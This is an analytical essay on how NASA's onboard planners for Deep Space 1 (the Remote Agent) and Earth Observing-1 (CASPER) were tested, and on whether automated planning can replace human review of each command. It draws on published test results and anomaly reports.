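| Image A | 10 | 18 | Covers must be open; adds 2 files |
| Turn back | 19 | 25 | Covers must be closed |
| Covers open for image B | 28 | 40 | Covers are open, and closed again at the end |
| Image B | 30 | 38 | Covers must be open; adds 2 files |
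| Downlink | 45 | 55 | Removes 10 files at the end |

CASPER compares the schedule with the model and finds two conflicts. The turn starts at minute 19, but the covers stay open until minute 20. The recorder also exceeds its limit from minute 30, when image B brings the total to 65 files, until the downlink ends at minute 55. Image A causes no conflict because it brings the total to exactly 63.

CASPER could repair the first conflict, over the covers, by moving the turn or closing the covers earlier. It moves the turn to minutes 20 to 26. The covers are closed from minute 20 to 28, so the move creates no new problem, and one conflict remains.

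The second repair deals with the recorder's capacity. CASPER could delete one of the images, move image B or, if a ground station were in view, add another downlink. It moves image B later, to run from minute 57 to 65, because the recorder has no room for all four new files until the downlink ends. The recorder now holds 63 files before the downlink, 53 after it and 55 once image B starts.

This repair resolves the schedule's only conflict, the recorder problem, but creates another. The covers still open for image B at minute 28 and close at minute 40, so they are closed when the image starts at minute 57.

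In the third repair, CASPER adjusts the covers again, moving their second open period to run from minute 55 to 67. It then rechecks the whole schedule, finds no conflicts and stops.

On the real satellite, CASPER's telemetry included the number of conflicts before and after each change, the type of conflict, and the repair method. Operators on the ground could therefore reconstruct a sequence like this one. A list of the options CASPER rejected wouldn't fit in the telemetry packet, so anyone who wanted to know why CASPER moved an image instead of deleting it had to retrieve the log files.

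For the same problem, the Remote Agent's planner would have placed the images one at a time. If it had tried to put image B before the downlink, propagation would have shown a total of 65 files, and the planner would have backtracked. It would never have held a full schedule that exceeded the recorder's limit.

### What a finished plan guarantees

For both planners, the guarantee is a conditional statement:

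> If the planner accepts plan P, then P satisfies every constraint in the domain model.

Jónsson and colleagues call the Remote Agent's procedure sound because it returns only plans that pass its final check. CASPER's equivalent check is whether its list of conflicts is empty. These checks make the plans correct by construction. The guarantee applies to the method, so a programming error in the planner could still produce a plan that breaks an encoded rule.

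The Remote Agent's planner could leave the times in a plan open. It guaranteed that a consistent set of times existed, and the executive picked one during the flight. If the plan in the first example covered 65 minutes instead of 60, the turn could start at any time from minute 10 to 15 and the thrusting at any time from minute 20 to 25. But these choices depend on each other. If the turn starts at minute 13, the thrusting can't start until minute 23. As Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) explain in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, the executive had to propagate times during the flight to keep its choices consistent.

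CASPER's guarantee has a different gap, because the spacecraft keeps carrying out the old plan while CASPER repairs it. To avoid changing an activity already under way, CASPER locked any activity due to start very soon. A conflict that appeared too late could therefore involve a locked activity. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues) reports that this happened in April 2004, when CASPER detected a conflict but had already committed to running an image-analysis program, and the executive blocked the command.

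The guarantee also applied in full only to the near future. A week of EO-1 operations included about 100 observations, made up of roughly 7,800 activities. Planning the whole week in that detail would have needed about 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had 32. It therefore planned about six hours ahead in detail and kept the rest of the week in outline, without checking how all the commands in the later observations would interact.

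A plan can satisfy every rule and still not be what the operators wanted. In the worked example, CASPER could have deleted image B and reached a conflict-free schedule one step sooner, and that schedule would have satisfied the constraints just as well. Tran and colleagues report a similar case from January 2005. Operators had turned on EO-1's transceiver by hand for an unscheduled contact. The next scheduled contact included a command to turn the transceiver on, but the model didn't allow it to go from "on" to "on", so CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting that contact.

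These plans describe what should happen if events go as the model predicts. *Embedding planning technology into satellite systems* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues) describes a planner, demonstrated only in simulation, that also plans responses to threats that may arise at any moment. In its example, a burst of solar radiation can damage an open camera after two units of time, and closing the shutter takes one. The planner either proves that its responses will prevent every such failure, considering only the threats in its model, or reports that it can't guarantee safety.

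### When the planner finds no plan

The guarantee can't be the only test of a planner, because a planner that never produced a plan would never break a rule. Smith and colleagues say that a planner can fail by producing an incorrect plan or by producing none within its time limit. They call finding a plan in time "convergence".

In theory, the Remote Agent's planner could always find a plan if one existed. Jónsson and colleagues prove this for the basic procedure by imagining a guide that already knows a valid plan and makes each choice to match it. The proof shows that some series of choices leads to a plan, but it sets no limit on how long the planner might take to find it. Some search rules also weakened the result by excluding certain options entirely, for example by trying a token only in its earliest possible position. This saved time, but the excluded options could include the only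 ones that worked.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Smith and colleagues conclude that there will always be cases where a valid plan exists but the planner can't find it in time. Testers can at most show that the planner finds a plan in time for the most likely inputs and for a high proportion of the others.

Tighter constraints can make this worse. In the 60-minute example, only one order of activities works, and a new rule requiring a five-minute pause after each turn would leave no valid plan. In larger problems, a valid plan may still exist but take much longer to find. Deep Space 1's team ran into this late in the project when they shortened the experiment from six days to two. The shorter schedule had no slack between activities, so the planner backtracked more and failed to converge in cases where it had previously succeeded.

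An extra rule can also speed up a search by revealing dead ends sooner, but it can never add a valid plan. If engineers encode a rule more strictly than its English version requires, the planner may therefore run out of time looking for a plan that the stricter rule allows.

Whether a spacecraft can safely go without a plan depends on the mission. The Remote Agent's executive could put Deep Space 1 into an idle state where it could wait indefinitely without harm. Muscettola and colleagues point out that waiting during a comet encounter would lose all of the encounter's science, because the comet would be out of sight before the planner had finished. They also discuss Cassini, which had to enter orbit around Saturn while the planet blocked contact with Earth. A spacecraft that waited for a plan at that point would miss its chance to enter orbit.

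Both planners could make planning easier by dropping goals. The Remote Agent's planner could reject requests for navigation images that it had no time for, and CASPER could delete low-priority observations. This is a sensible way to stay within the rules, but it means that operators need to judge a planner by how much of the requested work it drops as well as by its rule violations.

### The argument for dropping per-command review

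The case for dropping per-command review starts with an argument by Smith and colleagues. They define a correct plan as one that commands the spacecraft consistently with the accepted requirements, which here include the flight rules. They write that plans will be correct if the planner enforces the model and the model entails the requirements. They add that engineers must also check that the requirements are complete and correct.

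This gives three premises, but they are not enough to show that nobody needs to review the commands. A full version of the argument looks like this:

| | Premise | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner enforces its model. | Smith and colleagues |
| 2 | The model entails the stated requirements, so any plan that satisfies the model also satisfies them. | Smith and colleagues |
| 3 | The requirements are complete and correct. | Smith and colleagues |
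| 4 | What the spacecraft executes is what the planner planned. | Added to complete the argument |
| 5 | Per-command review adds nothing beyond checking rules. | Added to complete the argument |

Smith and colleagues don't conclude that per-command review is unnecessary. On Deep Space 1, nobody could intervene between the planner's output and its execution, which they give as a reason for extensive testing.

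The argument needs the premise about execution because a correct plan offers no protection if the spacecraft does not follow it. It also needs the premise about review, since reviewers look for other faults as well as broken rules.

The Remote Agent's designers had reasons to want software to take over this work. Writing before the flight, Muscettola and colleagues note that traditional planetary missions needed ground crews of 100 to 300 people, while NASA wanted missions with small teams and budgets under 100 million dollars. The small crew that operated the Sojourner rover on Mars for two months became so tired that they made commanding errors and missed scientific opportunities. Human checking is hard to defend as a dependable safeguard if the people doing it are exhausted.

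A spacecraft may face so many combinations of failures that no team, however large, could write and check a response to each one in advance. Conventional flight software simplifies the problem, for instance by assuming that only one thing will fail at a time. Muscettola and colleagues argue that this makes the software either brittle or very inefficient, and is one reason missions need so many operators. An onboard planner can work out a response to the situation that arises, but only if it doesn't have to wait for someone on Earth to approve every command.

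I think the best argument for the planner goes beyond cost, because reviewers can check a model once and apply the result to every plan made from it.

Reviewers have to check each new command sequence from scratch, and a single week on EO-1 involved thousands of activities. A review of the model remains valid as long as the model does.

This is why Muscettola and colleagues wanted to keep the domain model separate from the search rules. The model defines what the spacecraft can safely do, whatever its goals, while the search rules only help the planner find a plan quickly. If the separation holds, a mistake in a search rule can slow planning or leave a goal unmet, but it can't produce an unsafe plan. Reviewers can then concentrate on the model. The team avoided using ready-made networks of tasks, partly because such networks tend to mix the two kinds of knowledge.

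Experience with planners gives the argument some practical support. After the Remote Agent's first run stopped early, the team needed a new set of activities at short notice. Jónsson and colleagues report that developing, testing and approving a new sequence of complex activities usually takes several days, but that with the planner the team developed a new scenario in less than an hour. The comparison favors the planner a little, since the hour doesn't include testing. The team still checked the result before flight by running the full six-hour scenario in real time on a flight processor, which took much of the night.

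Chien and colleagues (2000) report that an automated planner for DATA-CHASER, a Space Shuttle payload, cut commanding effort by 80 percent and increased science return by 40 percent compared with sequences written by hand. On Orbital Express, a mission with two spacecraft, operators used ASPEN to help plan operations. *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness in Operations Planning* (Knight, Chouinard and colleagues, 2014) reports that planning errors fell and that operators never sent a misconfigured command. People still helped produce those plans, so the results don't show what the planner would have achieved without them.

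The argument is strongest as a comparison with command review, which is also fallible. A defender of the planner only has to show that dropping review leaves the spacecraft no worse off, even if some of the five premises hold imperfectly. For example, if a flight rule is missing from the list, a reviewer who checks commands against the same list will also miss the problem.

A defender can also concede that people should check what the spacecraft is supposed to do. When operators send goals, they can review those goals, which are much shorter than the commands and state the intention directly. A reviewer can easily see that a goal names the wrong volcano, whereas the same mistake in a command sequence may appear only as an unexpected angle. In this version of the argument, people still review the model and the goals, but not the commands that the planner derives from them.

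The comparison fails if reviewers know things that are not on the list. An experienced engineer may object to a command because it resembles one that caused trouble before, even though nobody wrote a rule against it. Where a rule is missing, the reviewer's knowledge may be the only protection left. Two premises can therefore be false at once, that the requirements are complete and that review adds nothing beyond checking rules.

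## Does the planner obey its own model? Tests of the Remote Agent

The argument for dropping review of each command depends first on the premise that the planner enforces its model. The Remote Agent's search procedure is designed to do this, but the code could still contain mistakes. To look for them, the team gave the planner several hundred test problems and checked the resulting plans by computer. Some of these tests are also relevant to another premise, that any plan consistent with the model meets the stated requirements.

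Ideally, Smith and colleagues would have proved that premise about the model. They thought a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the general question is almost certainly undecidable, so no procedure could answer it in every case. Testers of conventional flight software try to exercise every path through the code. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, rule this out for the Remote Agent because it had to respond to an immense number of situations, so the team had to test a sample instead.

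### Choosing the test cases

The team described each planning problem with 20 parameters. Some set the goals, such as how many asteroids to photograph in a navigation session and how hard to run the ion engine. Others set the spacecraft's starting state, such as whether the camera was on. The rest included the plan's start time, the length of turns, and the seed for the random choices in the search.

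Many parameters had far too many possible values to test them all, so a test engineer who knew the model picked a few that seemed likely to cause trouble. When the engineer had no intuition about which values to pick, they used a high, a middle and a low value. The tests used six turn durations between 30 and 1,200 seconds. Even these few values per parameter allow about 30 billion combinations, although some could never occur.

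The team sampled the combinations in two ways. In the all-values set, each case changed one parameter of a baseline problem that the planner could already solve, and every chosen value appeared at least once. If parameter i has vᵢ values, the set needs this many cases:

1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1)

The test set has one case for the baseline and one for each alternative value. A failure is easy to diagnose because the failing case differs from a working one in only one value.

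The all-pairs set tested combinations. For any two parameters, every pair of their chosen values appeared together in at least one case. This takes surprisingly few cases, because each case covers many pairs at once. Three parameters with two values each allow eight combinations, for example, but four cases cover all the pairs:

| Case | Camera | Turn | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Short | Early |
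| 2 | Off | Long | Late |
| 3 | Ready | Short | Late |
| 4 | Ready | Long | Early |

Case 2 combines a late start with the camera off, and case 3 combines a late start with a short turn. No case combines all three conditions, so these tests would miss a bug that needs all of them. The method does scale well, because the number of cases grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A few hundred cases can cover a system with 80 parameters.

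The team also had to avoid impossible problems. For instance, the 12-hour version of the experiment never ran the ion engine, so a test case combining the two would have been meaningless. The team divided the legal inputs into three groups and generated both sets of cases for each, producing 119 all-values cases and 126 all-pairs cases. Another 22 cases tested the planner's interfaces with other software.

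These numbers add up to 267, but Smith and colleagues give the total as 289. They may have counted the 22 interface cases twice. Bernard and colleagues report about 269 planner tests, which the team repeated for each of six software releases.

Automatic checking made the tests possible, but people's time still limited how many the team could run. One round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks, of which running the cases and the checking programs took only 0.1. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took three weeks, largely because the planner's inputs kept changing. Reading the results and filing bug reports took another two, and the team spent the rest confirming that earlier fixes had worked. The checking programs could detect failures but not their causes, and finding out why the planner had produced no plan was particularly slow.

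### A program that checks plans

A test oracle is a program that checks whether an output is correct. The oracle for convergence was trivial, since it only had to check whether the planner produced a plan within the time limit. Feather and Smith built a plan checker to test whether the plan was correct.

The checker loads a finished plan into a database and checks each constraint with queries. For example, the Idle_Segment compatibility requires a thrust segment on either side of every idle segment. One query checks whether a thrust segment starts at the exact moment each idle segment ends, and the checker reports an anomaly if any idle segment lacks one. It queries the two sides separately, so testers can tell which one failed.

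Feather began by translating a few constraints by hand. The model had more than 200, and he expected the modellers to keep changing them, so he wrote a program that translated any constraint in the planner's language into a database query. When the modellers revised the constraints, the testers could run the translator again. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

Checking a plan is easier than finding one because every token is already in place, leaving the checker no choices to make. The Remote Agent's planner built one plan with 154 tokens, which form fewer than 24,000 ordered pairs. Checking every pair against 200 constraints would take fewer than five million comparisons, a small job for a computer. Doubling the number of tokens would roughly quadruple the work, whereas the planner's search can grow exponentially.

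The checker can therefore be simpler than the planner, with fewer places for mistakes. It was still harder to write than Feather had expected. The constraint language had many features that his hand-translated sample didn't include, and early versions of the checker raised a lot of false alarms. Real anomalies were rare, so when a plan seemed to have many, Feather assumed that he had misunderstood the notation and asked the planning experts. This saved time, but it made the checker less independent of the planner. If the experts had misunderstood a constraint, Feather could have copied their misunderstanding into the checker.

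A checker that wrongly approves a plan is a worse problem, because nothing prompts anyone to investigate. Feather planted errors in good plans to see whether the checker would catch them. He also used the rationale that came with each plan, which listed the constraints the planner had taken into account for each activity. He required these to be exactly the constraints that the checker treated as relevant.

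The planning experts asked for more than a pass or a fail, partly because a plan can pass trivially. A plan that never runs the engine satisfies every constraint on thrusting, but it provides no evidence that the planner handles thrusting correctly. The checker therefore reported trivial passes separately, and for each meaningful pass it listed the tokens that satisfied the constraint. The testers could then see which constraints a plan had exercised.

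### What the checker compared the plans with

Checking plans against constraints translated from the domain model can show only whether the planner obeys the model. If a modeller encodes a flight rule wrongly, the planner follows the wrong constraint, the translator copies it into the query used to check the plan, and the plan passes. Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself".

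They therefore needed a separate definition of a correct plan. The planning team wrote a small set of requirements directly in logic rather than in the planner's restricted language. Spacecraft engineers then reviewed English versions of the requirements, and the checker tested each plan against the logical versions. The single queries for rules that modellers had split into several constraints served the same purpose. NASA Tech Briefs (2001) describes the same two uses of the program. The program can translate and verify the constraints automatically, but it can test the intent behind a constraint only after people have written that intent out.

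Suppose a modeller tries to encode the rule against taking pictures while thrusting by requiring every image to lie inside a token showing that the engine has power. The engine also has power while it thrusts, so the planner could schedule an image then. This plan would satisfy the translated constraint, because the image lies inside the required token, but it would violate a separately written requirement that no image overlap thrusting.

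| Fault | Check against translated constraints | Check against separate requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The planner ignores an encoded constraint | Detects it if a test plan breaks the constraint | Detects it only if the plan also breaks a requirement |
| The model encodes a rule wrongly | Misses it | Detects it if a requirement covers the rule and a test plan breaks it |
| Nobody stated the rule | Misses it | Misses it |

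The separate requirements were a much better test of the model, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the list could be incomplete and that the logical formulas the checker ran might not have meant the same thing as the English sentences the engineers approved. The planning team also helped draft the requirements, so anything it had overlooked in the model could easily be missing from the list too. The reviewing engineers were the main protection against that.

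This distinction changes the meaning of one of the project's claims. Feather and Smith write that they checked thousands of test cases for adherence to "hundreds of flight rules". The only count they give in the hundreds is of planner constraints, and Smith and colleagues call the separate set small, so the tests largely checked constraints from the planner's own model. Some of those expressed flight rules, but others, like Idle_Segment, kept schedules tidy or helped keep running totals. The project therefore had mostly evidence that the planner followed its model, and less evidence that the model was right. A reader could take the claim to mean that engineers had listed hundreds of safety rules and confirmed that the plans obeyed them, which would be strong evidence about the model as well as the planner.

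The team had one more check that didn't rely on the planner's constraints. Nayak and colleagues report that the spacecraft's subsystem engineers reviewed records of what the Remote Agent did in ground runs, and that the team ran automated flight rule checks. This resembles ordinary command review, but it covered only the nominal scenarios, in which the experiment went as expected, and not the many plans the software might produce after a failure.

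### The defects

Smith and colleagues sorted the planner's defects by type and by how the team found them. The all-pairs column below counts only defects that the all-values cases missed. The "other" column counts defects found by the interface tests and those that people came across during development.

| Type of defect | All-values | Added by all-pairs | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
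| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

The 51 correctness defects show that a planner designed to be correct by construction can still produce incorrect plans during development. A plan could be incorrect because the planner broke its own model or because it faithfully followed a bad constraint. The paper doesn't separate the defects by cause, so we can't tell from them how often the planner broke its model.

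The premise about enforcement depends on the engine, which is the general program that searches for plans, as opposed to the model of a particular spacecraft. The planned tests were poor at finding the engine's defects. The all-values and all-pairs cases together caught 88 percent of the convergence and correctness defects but only about half of the interface and engine defects. Of the 57 engine defects, 30 were found in other ways. The team chose its cases to vary the goals and conditions, which doesn't necessarily expose mistakes in the program.

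Bernard and colleagues report far fewer problems with the engine. They count 233 problem reports for the planner, of which about 45 percent concerned the model and less than 10 percent the engine. At most 23 reports therefore concerned the engine, fewer than half of the 57 defects in the other paper. Testers filed failures with similar causes as a single report, which may explain part of the gap, or the two papers may have defined the engine differently. Neither paper explains the difference.

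How much to trust the planner depends partly on which count is used. The engine was sound fairly early and most of the problems were elsewhere, especially in the model, according to Bernard and colleagues' figures, whereas Smith and colleagues' figures make the engine the largest source of defects. Reassuringly, Bernard and colleagues add that the last report about the engine dates from September 1998, eight months before the flight.

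### Problems the planned tests missed

The team found one bug by luck while integrating the software. It depended on a combination of three continuous quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation session, and the length of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid.

An invented example shows why the planned tests could miss such a bug. Suppose the planner fails only if the start-up time and the turn time add up to within a minute of the time before the session. With a session 60 minutes away, a 25-minute start-up and a 35-minute turn would trigger the bug, but a 20-minute start-up and the same turn would not. All-pairs testing guarantees that every pair of values for two of these quantities appears in some test, but the third value in that test may not meet the condition that triggers the bug. Even testing every combination of three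 values would help only if the engineer had happened to choose values that add up this way. An engineer who wrote down the equation relating the three quantities could have worked out the dangerous values directly. Nayak and colleagues trace the omission to the program that generated the test cases, which did not account for how the model's constraints interacted.

Some of the tested ranges were also wrong. The tests included only turns of 20 minutes or less, but some real turns took over an hour. Such a long turn leaves much less time for everything else in the plan, so the planner had to solve harder problems than any in the test set.

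The goals changed in March 1999, when Deep Space 1's managers told the team not to turn the camera off because they were worried about the effect on its temperature. They also wanted only about 12 hours of thrusting, so that the spacecraft would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The planned six-day experiment would have turned the camera off three times and thrust for about four days, so the team cut it to two days. Most of the testing had used variations on the six-day and 12-hour versions of the experiment.

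Smith and colleagues write that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but later say that the compressed schedule caused new convergence failures. Both statements can be true if Smith and colleagues didn't count running out of time as a bug. Nayak and colleagues' account fits that reading. The team submitted 22 requests for changes to the planner in 1999, and in the vast majority of cases the planner had worked correctly but failed to find a plan in time. These failures mattered because they could easily have occurred in flight after something else had gone wrong.

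It was too late to rebuild the whole test set, so the team designed the two-day schedule to avoid the worst interactions between constraints. They then concentrated on testing whether the planner could still find a plan if a failure forced it to start again partway through. The two days contained 172,800 possible starting times, one for each second. The testers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, then ran 88 cases at, near and between those times.

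These cases revealed two new bugs. The testers also calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days, and they prepared procedures for that event. This method was more efficient than all-pairs testing, since 88 well-chosen cases gave an estimate for every starting time. But it relied on analysis that people who understood the model had already done by hand, and it covered only one source of variation.

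Fixing the remaining problems was also risky, because any repair changed software that had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. From January 1999, a board of senior project members had to approve every change to the Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10.

Bernard and colleagues report that the team sometimes left a known weakness in the model and wrote a flight rule to keep operators from creating the situation that exposed it. This significantly qualifies the claim that the planner took over the flight rules. Some rules stayed outside the model because changing it had become too risky, and people had to make sure the planner never received a problem that would break them.

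### How much the tests support the premise

The planner showed no faults in flight. The failure to shut down the ion engine came from a timing error in the executive, not a bad plan. But the flight involved only a few plans. A planner that got one plan in ten wrong would still produce five good plans in a row more than half the time.

The ground tests are better evidence. Over six releases, the team checked the plans from several hundred problems against every constraint in the model and corrected the errors it found. In the last months, almost all the new planner faults were failures to find a plan. On this experiment, that was usually safer than producing a plan that violated the model, because the spacecraft could wait. It is reasonable to conclude that the planner very probably obeyed its model for the goals that Deep Space 1 flew.

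The tests are much weaker evidence that the planner would work with other goals. Smith and colleagues had very low confidence in how it would handle goal sets far from the baseline, and they had no objective measure of how reliable the finished planner was. Engineers could measure how much of a conventional program their tests exercised, but nobody had developed an equivalent measure for a planner's model. Operators who stop reviewing commands need to trust the planner with whatever goals they may send later. Fixing the goals in advance, as this experiment did, avoids that problem but gives up much of the flexibility that makes an onboard planner attractive.

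Broader testing looked feasible. Smith and colleagues estimated that about 140 parameters could describe any set of goals with up to three of each type. Covering every pair of values would take 175 cases with three values per parameter, or 337 with five. The all-values sets would need 884 and 1,700 cases, respectively. At the team's rate of about ten cases per working day, running the 884 cases would take almost 18 weeks for each software release. Even then, the tests could miss bugs that depend on three values at once.

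Bernard and colleagues concluded that the engine needed more attention. The team had focused its formal testing on the models and had tested the engines mainly as a side effect. They considered this reasonable for code that had worked with many models and gone unchanged for years, but some of the code was newer, and the team was still adding to the planner's engine in the autumn of 1998. For future missions they recommended formal methods, which prove mathematically how a program behaves. These methods are expensive, but developers could spread the cost over many missions because a planning engine can be reused without changes. Each new spacecraft would still need its own domain model, and a proof about the engine would not show that the model was right.

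## Does the model match the spacecraft? Building and correcting the Earth Observing-1 models

A planner that always follows its model can still break a flight rule if the model encodes the rule incorrectly. The argument for dropping command review therefore needs its second premise, that any plan the model allows also meets the stated requirements. Earth Observing-1 provides the best evidence on this premise, because CASPER commanded the satellite for far longer than the Remote Agent commanded Deep Space 1, and the team published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

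The team had to get two models right, CASPER's and the executive's. The executive's was more detailed but generally covered only the spacecraft's current state. Many constraints appeared in both, and an error in either model could block a good activity or allow a bad one.

### Where the constraints came from

Cichy and colleagues built the models one goal at a time, starting with simple goals, such as calibrating an instrument, and moving on to science observations, downlinks and turns. For each new goal, they first worked out which activities it needed. EO-1 was already in orbit, so they could look this up in reports on earlier science requests. From these they learned, for instance, that operators calibrated the instruments before and after every image.

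The engineers then looked for constraints on those activities. They took limits such as Hyperion's 19 minutes from the formal operations document, and the required gaps between activities from the operators' spreadsheets. They also read the documentation for EO-1's fault monitors, such as the one on Hyperion's temperature. They reasoned that acceptable operations shouldn't set off a monitor, so the models had to rule out anything that would.

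This is a sensible way to find rules, because an operation that sets off a monitor is probably a bad one. But it can miss bad operations that set off no monitor, since the monitors cover only what somebody chose to measure. The method also depends on complete documentation. *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, describes a flight test in November 2003 in which an undocumented automatic response switched off the recorder.

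Once the engineers had a draft model, they compared CASPER's command sequences with the ones operators had written for the same past requests, because a difference could mean the model was missing a constraint.

### Two kinds of review

EO-1's engineers and operators, who had about three years' experience flying the satellite, then checked the models for wrong parameters and false assumptions in a tabletop review. This review directly addressed whether the models matched the spacecraft, because it compared them with what people knew about it.

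Experts on each subsystem, including guidance, power, the recorder and Hyperion, did a separate safety review. They studied a description of the software and the commands it could send, and listed the ways the software might harm the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards in the operating procedures, CASPER, the executive and the basic flight software. Tran and colleagues write that they put in every safeguard that took reasonable effort. Because the experts started from possible harm rather than existing constraints, they could notice a hazard that no constraint covered.

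An example in Cichy and colleagues' paper shows how much depends on reviewers who know the hardware. In the definition of an activity that calibrates Hyperion, a comment in the code states that the instrument's cover must be open, but the constraint just below requires it to be closed. One of them must be wrong, and the code doesn't show which. The error may well exist only in the paper.

It matters because the team used a program to generate some of the executive's checks from CASPER's constraints. The generated check for this activity also requires a closed cover, again under a comment that calls for an open one. The program kept the two models consistent, but it would also have copied any mistake in CASPER's constraints. A test comparing the two models would therefore have found nothing wrong, although someone who knew how the calibration worked would have spotted the problem at once.

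### Testing around a baseline

The test plan had to show that both models encoded the satellite's operating and safety constraints correctly and that the software obeyed them. Each test case simulated seven days of operations. Its parameters described the goals, such as the number of observations and the length of each image, and the spacecraft, such as whether the instrument covers were open and how many files the recorder held.

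Cichy and colleagues calculated that testing just one normal value and one failure value for each of 36 parameters, in every combination, would take this many cases:

2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

One computer would need nearly 16 million years to run every case at two hours each. NASA's 2005 *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* gives the number of parameters as 38, which would quadruple the number of cases.

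The team instead defined a baseline scenario and varied it. In the baseline, EO-1 took at most five sets of images before a downlink, because the recorder could hold no more, and it almost always erased the recorder right after the downlink. It made the usual turns and reaction-wheel adjustments for each observation.

For each parameter, the engineers set a normal value, an acceptable range around it and some extreme values. An image, for example, normally took about eight seconds. Anything within five seconds of that was acceptable, and the extremes were zero and 60 seconds. For many test cases, the engineers drew values at random from a bell curve centred on the normal value, with about 95 percent of the curve inside the acceptable range. For other sets of cases, they favoured values outside that range.

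The simulator could also return a slightly different result from the one a command should have produced, or change any parameter at any time without a command. These cases tested how the software responded when the spacecraft departed from the plan.

NASA's report also describes all-values and all-pairs tests like the Remote Agent's. Five values for each of 38 parameters give 17,575 pairs of values, which the engineers planned to cover in fewer than 100 test cases.

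The software ran through more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months of testing. Six years contain about 313 seven-day periods, so this was only a few hundred test cases if each ran its full seven days, a similar number to the Remote Agent's.

Before a new build of the software could fly, it also had to run for a set time on each kind of testbed without an identified failure:

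| Testbed | What it could test | Failure-free running required |
|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | The models, but not realistic timing | 1 year |
| Single-board computers | The models and software under the flight operating system | 1 month |
| Flight testbeds | The software alongside EO-1's flight software | 1 week |

The requirements differ so much because only the workstations could run faster than real time, so simulating a week on a flight testbed took a week.

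The longest test runs, on workstations and single-board computers, gave the weakest evidence about whether the models were right, because the simulator checked each activity against the constraints in CASPER's own model. A wrong constraint would have passed every time, a problem the Remote Agent's testers also had. The EO-1 team partly avoided it by writing a separate safety monitor that used neither model. The flight testbeds also had a different simulator, which developers had built independently of the autonomy software and which included systems missing from both models. That simulator was better able to expose a false assumption, but builds had to run on it for only a week.

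### Parts missing from the testbeds

Even the best simulator was a poor copy of EO-1. The mission had done most of its testing on the satellite itself before launch, so the autonomy team found only one testbed, with little memory and limited realism. They paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better ones. The first took six months to arrive, and the last took a year to become fully functional. Chien and colleagues still considered them far below the standard of a mainstream mission such as the Mars Exploration Rovers. The flight testbeds had no real instruments, solid-state recorder or transceiver (the radio EO-1 used for ground contacts), so software had to imitate them.

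Some differences appeared as soon as the software flew. The instruments received the command to start recording several seconds after the executive had sent it, a serious delay for an image that takes eight seconds to record. The team changed the executive's model so that the executive would send the command earlier. They had also guessed how long the image-analysis programs would take on the satellite, and replaced the guesses with times measured in flight.

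Other differences were deliberate. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues explain in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that the executive's model originally contained many more safety constraints. Because telemetry arrived late and the processor was overloaded, checking them all delayed urgent commands, and instruments came on late and stayed on too long. The team therefore simplified the model and left out several checks for some time-critical commands. The reported consequence of the delays was extra data, but the 19-minute rule is meant to prevent instruments from staying on too long, so adding safety checks to a slow computer can evidently make operations less safe.

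CASPER's model contained simplifications too. A camera heater might take 30 to 60 seconds to warm up, but a model built the way Sherwood and colleagues describe always allows 60. The planner then has fewer times to consider, which shortens its search. Always allowing 60 seconds can waste up to half a minute and occasionally rule out a workable plan, but the camera never starts too early.

### The most common type of anomaly

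By July 2005 the team had recorded about 25 anomalies over more than 22 months, and four of them had led to lost images. Problems were more frequent after each new software release. Tran and colleagues sort the anomalies into modelling, software, operator and hardware errors, and report that modelling errors were the most common. They attribute many of these errors to simulators built on incorrect assumptions about the spacecraft.

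The published details don't confirm that ranking. NASA describes 14 of the anomalies individually and labels six as software errors, five as modelling errors and three as operator errors. The remaining 11 or so could easily include enough modelling errors to outnumber the software errors, but there is no public list of them.

The labels are also debatable. In February and June 2005, CASPER mishandled two overlapping observations, and in the February case EO-1 lost 11 images before operators found out why. NASA classes both as modelling errors, yet the team fixed them by patching the scheduling algorithm, which is part of the planner, not the model. Counting them as software errors would leave only three modelling errors among the 14. The team knew the full list and may well be right about the ranking, but the ranking is not a measured rate.

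### A downlink that could not start

On 15 July 2004 (14 July in NASA's later report), EO-1 was supposed to transmit all the images on its recorder to a ground station and then erase them. The contact began, but EO-1 didn't start transmitting the images. Operators noticed warnings from the executive in the telemetry, started the transmission by hand and received the images.

The team used the log files to find a constraint in the executive's model that required the transceiver's current and voltage readings to be at the right level before the executive could switch it on. Those readings were meaningful only when the transceiver was on, so the executive was waiting for a condition that only its next command could bring about.

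The software had completed several downlinks since January, and neither published account explains how they got past this constraint.

The executive also did not erase the recorder, because its model required a successful transmission first. That constraint was correct. If the executive had gone on to the next item in the plan, a mistake about the radio would have destroyed the images.

The tests couldn't have found the error. Because the testbed had no transceiver, its simulator supplied fixed current and voltage readings for one that was already on, so every simulated contact met the condition. A tabletop reviewer could easily have missed the error too, since checking the power levels before using a radio sounds like ordinary caution. The reviewer would have had to know when the readings became valid to see the problem.

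The team's solution was to remove the constraint.

### A contact that disappeared

The contact that CASPER deleted in January 2005, because its model didn't allow the transceiver to go from "on" to "on", is a second case of a constraint that didn't fit the spacecraft. The events of 31 January ran as follows:

1. Operators arranged an unscheduled contact without going through CASPER. They switched on the transceiver themselves, before they had a signal from the satellite.
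2. The executive recorded that the transceiver was on and passed this to CASPER.
3. CASPER's plan contained no command to switch it off before the next scheduled contact, so CASPER predicted that it would still be on.
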